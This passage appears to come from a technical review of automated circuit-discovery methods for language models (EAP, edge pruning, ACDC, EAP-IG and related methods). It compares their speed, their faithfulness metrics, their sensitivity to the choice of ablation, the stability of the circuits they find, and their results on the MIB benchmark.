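Gu, Nair and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework*, combined the two. They used EAP with a generous cut-off to remove the least promising edges, then ran edge pruning on the rest. This follows the plan that Syed, Rager and Conmy had suggested, with edge pruning in place of ACDC. Gu and colleagues compared the methods on IOI in GPT-2 Small, using one NVIDIA H100 GPU and removing about 94% of the edges each time:

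| Method | Time (seconds) | Accuracy | Logit difference | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 4 | 0.698 | 3.13 | not reported |
| Edge pruning | 2,921 | 0.772 | 3.48 | 0.190 |
| Hybrid | 1,579 | 0.759 | 3.42 | 0.188 |

The hybrid took 46% less time than edge pruning and gave nearly the same results, but it was still about 400 times slower than EAP. The hybrid also kept four heads that stop the model from repeating the wrong name. When EAP was used alone to find a small circuit, it lost some of these heads because their individual scores were low. Gu and colleagues tested only one task and one model, and they did not tune the cut-off for the EAP stage.

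### Correcting the estimate

Another option is to keep the gradient estimate and repair it. Zhang and Wang split its error into a part that depends on curvature, meaning how fast the gradient itself changes, and a smaller remainder. If δ is the change in a component's signal and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the metric, the corrected estimate is

gradient · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

In the example above, δ is 1 and the second derivative is −0.8. The correction is therefore −0.4, which lowers EAP's estimate from 0.8 to the true value of 0.4. The match is exact only because the function is quadratic.

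The curvature comes mostly from how later parts of the network respond to the patched signal. Zhang and Wang found that this downstream curvature was 2 to 66 times as large as the curvature at the patched component itself, and almost uncorrelated with it. Earlier fixes that dealt only with the component therefore could not have removed most of the error.

The errors below are averages over the five most important components, given as a percentage of the range of true effects. On IOI in Llama-3.1-8B, the correction cut the error from 19.8% to 8.4%. Splitting the change into five smaller steps and correcting each one reduced it to 3.5%. On IOI in Pythia-410M, however, the single correction overshot and raised the error from 22.3% to 47.5%. Five steps brought it down to 18.0%, only slightly better than no correction.

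The method is slower than EAP, and single-step runs on models of 8 billion parameters or more took 2.4 to 28.7 GPU-hours per task. Zhang and Wang therefore also developed a score that flags unreliable estimates. In GPT-2 Small, correcting only the flagged components gave 97% of the improvement for 28% of the computation. In a follow-up with Minxing Zheng, they used a few exact patching measurements to learn the estimate's systematic errors and correct the remaining estimates.

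Their main experiments score attention heads and neurons rather than edges. Even a perfect correction would only match the results of patching one component at a time, so it would still miss redundant inputs such as those of the OR gate.

### How large a model can these methods handle?

Conmy and colleagues hoped automation would bring circuit research to large models, and ACDC's successors have been run on models much larger than GPT-2 Small. Hanna and colleagues ran EAP-IG on models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, where measuring the circuits' faithfulness took longer than finding them. Wu and Barez used EAP-IG on Llama-3-8B, whose graph has about 1.6 million edges. Edge pruning has been used on CodeLlama-13B, which is still less than a tenth of the size of GPT-3, released in 2020.

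A method can run on a large model without finding a small circuit in it. Wu and Barez applied EAP-IG to individual multiple-choice exam questions in Llama-3.2-1B, which has 386,713 edges. The circuit needed about 200,000 edges, more than half the total, to score 0.6 on a faithfulness scale from 0 to 1. They then generated nine paraphrases of each question, found a circuit from every version and kept the one that best reproduced the model's answer to the original. This reached the same score with 5,000 edges, so small circuits did exist, but EAP-IG had missed them when it computed gradient scores from the original question alone.

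On Llama-3-8B, the paraphrase method's 5,000-edge circuits scored only 0.4 on average, and EAP-IG alone could not match that even with 300,000 edges. Wu and Barez concluded that EAP-IG alone can make a model's mechanism look much denser than it is.

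## Does a high faithfulness score show that a circuit is right?

Because a circuit can resemble the hand-made one and still fail at the task, researchers also measure its faithfulness, or how much of the model's behaviour remains when they ablate everything else. On IOI, the usual measure is the percentage of the model's logit difference that the circuit recovers:

faithfulness = 100 × (F_correct − F_incorrect) / (M_correct − M_incorrect)

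M stands for the full model's scores for the right and wrong names, and F for the same scores when only the circuit is intact. At 100%, the circuit separates the two names as strongly as the full model does. Above 100% it separates them more strongly, and below zero it scores the wrong name higher. Wang and colleagues reported 87% for their IOI circuit.

### How the test affects the score

Miller and colleagues identified six choices that a researcher makes in such a test:

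- how finely to divide the model (layers, heads or single neurons, for example)
- whether to ablate nodes, edges or whole paths from input to output
- what to put in place of the removed signals
- whether to ablate at every token position or only at some
- whether to damage a clean run or repair a corrupted one
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it

They compared seven published studies and found that no two had made the same six choices.

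The IOI circuit's 87% faithfulness score came from mean ablation of nodes at specific token positions. But Wang and colleagues had described their circuit as a set of edges, and the score rose substantially when Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead. Ablating edges at specific token positions, which matches the original description most closely, gave a median score well over 100%. Ablating at every token position lowered the score, as did resample ablation, and some combinations gave scores below zero. Using more prompts to compute the mean raised the score.

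The score also depends on whether you average across prompts before or after dividing the circuit's result by the model's. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, while the circuit's is 3 and 1.5. Both average 2.25, so the circuit scores 100% if you average first. If you divide first, the circuit scores 75% and 300% on the two prompts, which average 187.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and dividing first gave their circuit a substantially higher score.

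Ablation can also add information. On a task of identifying which of three sports an athlete plays, mean ablation of the whole model reduced Pythia-2.8B's accuracy to about 33%, the level of chance. Resample ablation reduced it to 0%, because the replacement signals came from an athlete in a different sport and favored a wrong answer.

Many studies keep all the outgoing edges of any component that has at least one edge in the circuit, which lets information through on edges that the algorithm never selected. When Makou and colleagues applied this practice to the edges common to all the ACDC circuits they found in a model, accuracy on a copying task was 22 to 85 percentage points higher than when they kept only those edges.

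### Extreme scores on single prompts

An average score can also hide large differences between prompts. Miller and colleagues found that the middle half of the IOI circuit's scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few prompts had scores in the tens of thousands of percent. They concluded that the circuit reproduces the model's behaviour on average but not on many individual prompts.

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, argue that this spread is largely benign. They define faithfulness as the circuit's response to replacing the corrupted prompt with the clean one, divided by the full model's response to the same change. If the full model's response is 0.01 and the circuit's is 0.21, faithfulness is 2,100% even though the two responses differ by only 0.2.

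They checked this by measuring the gap without dividing. The full model tended to respond least on the prompts with the worst scores, and the undivided gap tended to be smaller on those prompts. Small denominators probably also explain the most extreme IOI scores. They are a less convincing explanation for the wide spread of the middle half of the scores, which doesn't depend on a few such prompts.

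### The correct circuit depends on the ablation

One edge in tracr-xproportion carries only position information. This doesn't vary between inputs, so the model needs the edge under zero ablation but not under resample ablation. Both results are correct, but only zero ablation treats working out the positions as part of the task.

The 2023 comparison used resample ablation to find circuits but judged them against the edges needed under zero ablation. When Miller and colleagues instead used the edges needed under resample ablation as the reference, ACDC recovered the circuit perfectly, as did versions of SP and HISP adapted to work on edges. Miller and colleagues found the same for tracr-reverse, so ACDC's poor resample scores on the two Tracr tasks were largely due to the mismatched reference.

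This also applies to ordinary language models. Miller and colleagues recommend zero ablation if an IOI circuit should include whatever makes the model produce a name at all, and mean ablation if the circuit should only choose between names.

### Can a worse circuit get a better score?

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether faithfulness picks the better of two circuits of equal size. They used four tasks in pretrained language models (IOI, Greater-Than, Docstring and acronym completion) and ten in the small InterpBench models, whose circuits are known. They ran ACDC, EAP, EAP-IG and an edge version of SP 30 times on each task, with different random seeds.

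Each circuit's faithfulness score is its KL divergence from the full model on 100 prompts. Its held-out behaviour is the share of another 100 prompts on which it gives the same answer as the model, except on Greater-Than, where the measure counts valid years instead. A pair of circuits is misranked if the one with the better faithfulness score has the worse held-out behaviour.

On the four pretrained-model tasks, KL faithfulness misranked 20.6% of the pairs of ACDC circuits. The rate was 15.9% for EAP, 24.4% for EAP-IG and 13.2% for the edge version of SP. A random score would misrank about half of untied pairs, so KL faithfulness was informative but far from reliable.

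These errors were small. In the misranked ACDC pairs, the circuit with the better score did worse on held-out prompts by an average of 0.87 percentage points. Geng and colleagues tested each prompt with three different sets of replacement signals, so on a task with one answer per prompt, 0.87 points is fewer than three answers out of 300. They counted a pair as misranked however small the gap was, so in many pairs a different sample of prompts might have reversed which circuit counted as better.

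Geng and colleagues blame context distortion, by which they mean that replacing the signals outside a circuit changes the inputs to the components inside it, so a circuit may score well because it is robust to the replacements. But they also measured held-out behaviour under resample ablation, so their standard of comparison has the same weakness. Since both measurements use resample ablation, some of the disagreement must come from what they measure. KL divergence compares all the probabilities, whereas held-out behaviour usually depends only on the top answer, which a tiny shift can change if two candidates are close.

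Changing the ablation had a larger effect. When Geng and colleagues built circuits by swapping edges in and out of the Greater-Than reference, KL faithfulness misranked 4.4% of pairs under resample ablation and 53.4% under zero ablation. The average loss in the zero-ablation cases was 25.5 points. But they still measured held-out behaviour with resample ablation, so the result mainly confirms that the two ablations can favour very different circuits.

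To test their explanation more directly, they took 100 misranked pairs with a gap of at least 0.5 points and restored some of the full model's original signals outside the circuits. This reversed the ranking in 96 cases, both on the prompts used for the search and on held-out ones. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the available groups of connections was enough.

The experiment shows that the rankings depend on the replacement signals. It doesn't show that the restored setting is a fairer test, because the search had up to 50 attempts per pair and might overturn correct rankings too. The restored signals may also give a circuit information that it could not compute itself, so Geng and colleagues offer the procedure as a diagnosis, not a new score. They acknowledge that a circuit can match the model's answers without using the same mechanism.

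### The best method depends on the measure

The same experiment compared the methods' circuits at equal size. These are the average held-out results, in per cent, on the pretrained-model tasks:

| Task | Reference circuit | ACDC | EAP | EAP-IG | Edge version of SP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 99.00 | 94.72 | 90.47 | 98.07 | 85.58 |
| Greater-Than | 99.67 | 98.69 | 95.79 | 99.70 | 99.79 |
| Docstring | 34.00 | 35.99 | 27.93 | 34.50 | 37.19 |
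| Acronym | 87.67 | 85.50 | 84.26 | 83.00 | 33.12 |

ACDC's circuits beat EAP's on all four tasks, including the three on which EAP had the higher average AUC in 2023. ACDC beat EAP-IG on two of the four and lost on the other two. EAP-IG had the best average on all ten InterpBench tasks, and ACDC beat EAP on seven of them.

To get these circuits, Geng and colleagues followed ACDC's sequence of deletions and stopped when the circuit reached the size of the reference, which for IOI was 963 edges. They did not use the circuits that ACDC would return at a chosen threshold.

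ACDC had a much larger lead over EAP-IG in the copying experiments by Makou and colleagues, who kept only the selected edges. On Pythia-1.4B, ACDC's circuits got 88% of the prompts right, while EAP-IG's circuits of the same size got 2%. EAP-IG needed five times as many edges to reach 60%. Makou and colleagues point out that methods that rank edges independently can return edges that don't connect into a working circuit.

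### Do different circuits mean different mechanisms?

If a circuit is the model's mechanism for a task, a new sample of similar prompts should produce much the same circuit. Wu and colleagues drew four samples of 1,000 prompts for each task and found that the circuits EAP-IG found changed from one sample to the next.

They reduced the problem with a method called CEAP, which changes how EAP-IG combines its gradients. EAP-IG multiplies the total change in an edge's signal by the average gradient. CEAP instead multiplies each gradient by the change over its own step and adds the results. Suppose a signal rises from 0 to 0.9 in the first step and from 0.9 to 1 in the second, with gradients of 1 and 0. EAP-IG gives 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, while CEAP gives 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. CEAP's circuits were at least as stable as EAP-IG's and about as faithful.

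The circuits CEAP found still depended on how the task was phrased. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 Small, the sentence templates fell into two groups whose circuits had almost no edges in common, though circuits within each group shared many. Wu and colleagues concluded that it may be impossible to find one complete circuit for a task, since people can phrase a task in countless ways.

That conclusion assumes that circuits with different edges work differently. Makou and colleagues tested this assumption with 75 ACDC circuits for the copying task, varying only how common the words in the prompts were. In Pythia-1.4B, 21–27% of the edges appeared in all three circuits found from separate samples of equally common words. Yet the circuits did about as well on one another's samples as on their own.

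Edges that ACDC selected for only one word-frequency group were not specialised for that group. When Makou and colleagues added them to the edges common to all groups, the gain in accuracy on the other groups was 81–97% of the gain on the group they came from. To check the tests, they trained small models to use two different rules, and the same tests detected the difference.

In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) found the opposite problem, in which one faithful circuit contains two mechanisms. They ran EAP-IG on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a mixture of addition problems and questions about which object is in which box. The resulting circuit scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box questions, where a score of 1 matches the full model. A circuit found from addition alone scored −0.17 on the box questions, so the two tasks evidently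 rely on different mechanisms. Of the mixed circuit's edges, 98% also appeared in at least one of the circuits found from a single task.

They then compared variants of the same task, such as IOI sentences with two people and with three. For each pair of variants, they tested whether each circuit worked about as well on the other variant as that variant's own circuit. Both circuits did in only 43 of 136 pairs. In 86 pairs only one did, which could mean that one mechanism includes the other or that they partly overlap. In seven pairs neither did, which is the clearest evidence of separate mechanisms.

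The two studies agree on similar tasks. All nine pairs that Rai and colleagues tested on repeated sequences, a task much like copying, transferred in both directions. Median edge overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways and 0.55 for pairs that transferred only one way, so swapping circuits between sets of prompts is more informative than counting shared edges.

### A common benchmark

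Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, responded to the variety of tests by fixing many of the choices in advance. Their benchmark covers IOI, arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice question in four language models, along with an InterpBench model. Every prompt comes with a fixed corrupted partner, so all methods face the same version of the task. If m is the logit difference, C the circuit, N the full model and ∅ the model with everything ablated, faithfulness is

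f = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(N) − m(∅)]

The benchmark measures f for circuits that contain from 0.1% to 100% of the model's edges, then combines the results into two scores. If k is the share of edges kept,

CPR = ∫ f dk and CMD = ∫ |1 − f| dk, with k running from 0 to 1

CPR (integrated circuit performance ratio) is higher for circuits that do the task well, even if they do it better than the full model. CMD (integrated circuit-model distance) measures how far the circuits' performance is from the full model's, whether better or worse, so zero is best. Leaving out the IOI heads that work against the right answer could therefore improve CPR and worsen CMD.

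Mueller and colleagues found that gradient-based attribution and methods that learn masks did best, with EAP-IG ahead on average. On IOI in Qwen-2.5 0.5B, for example, the CMD was 0.02 for EAP-IG, 0.03 for a mask-learning method and 0.72 for random circuits.

Averaging over circuit sizes avoids choosing a threshold, but it gives small circuits little weight, because circuits with less than 10% of the edges cover only a tenth of the range of k. A method could do badly at the sizes where a circuit is simple enough to study and still get a good CMD. This may help explain why EAP-IG leads the benchmark but fails in the small copying circuits that Makou and colleagues tested.

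*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that later entrants improved on these results. One team combined the scores of several methods and raised CPR on IOI in GPT-2 Small from EAP-IG's 1.85 to 2.43. To reduce instability, another team discarded edges whose estimated effect changed sign when the prompts were resampled. Its CMD matched or beat EAP-IG's on several tasks but was much worse on multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1 8B (0.45 against EAP-IG's 0.14).

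Neither set of published results includes ACDC. The nearest method in MIB patches each edge exactly while leaving the others intact, so it lacks ACDC's step-by-step search. Mueller and colleagues ran it on only a few combinations of model and task, with fewer examples, because it was slow. It had the best CMD on IOI in GPT-2 Small, at 0.02, but scored 0.49 on the same task in Qwen. In the InterpBench model its AUC was 0.28, below the 0.44 for random scores, whereas ACDC has recovered circuits well in other models of that kind. The benchmark's ranking therefore doesn't show how ACDC compares with EAP-IG.
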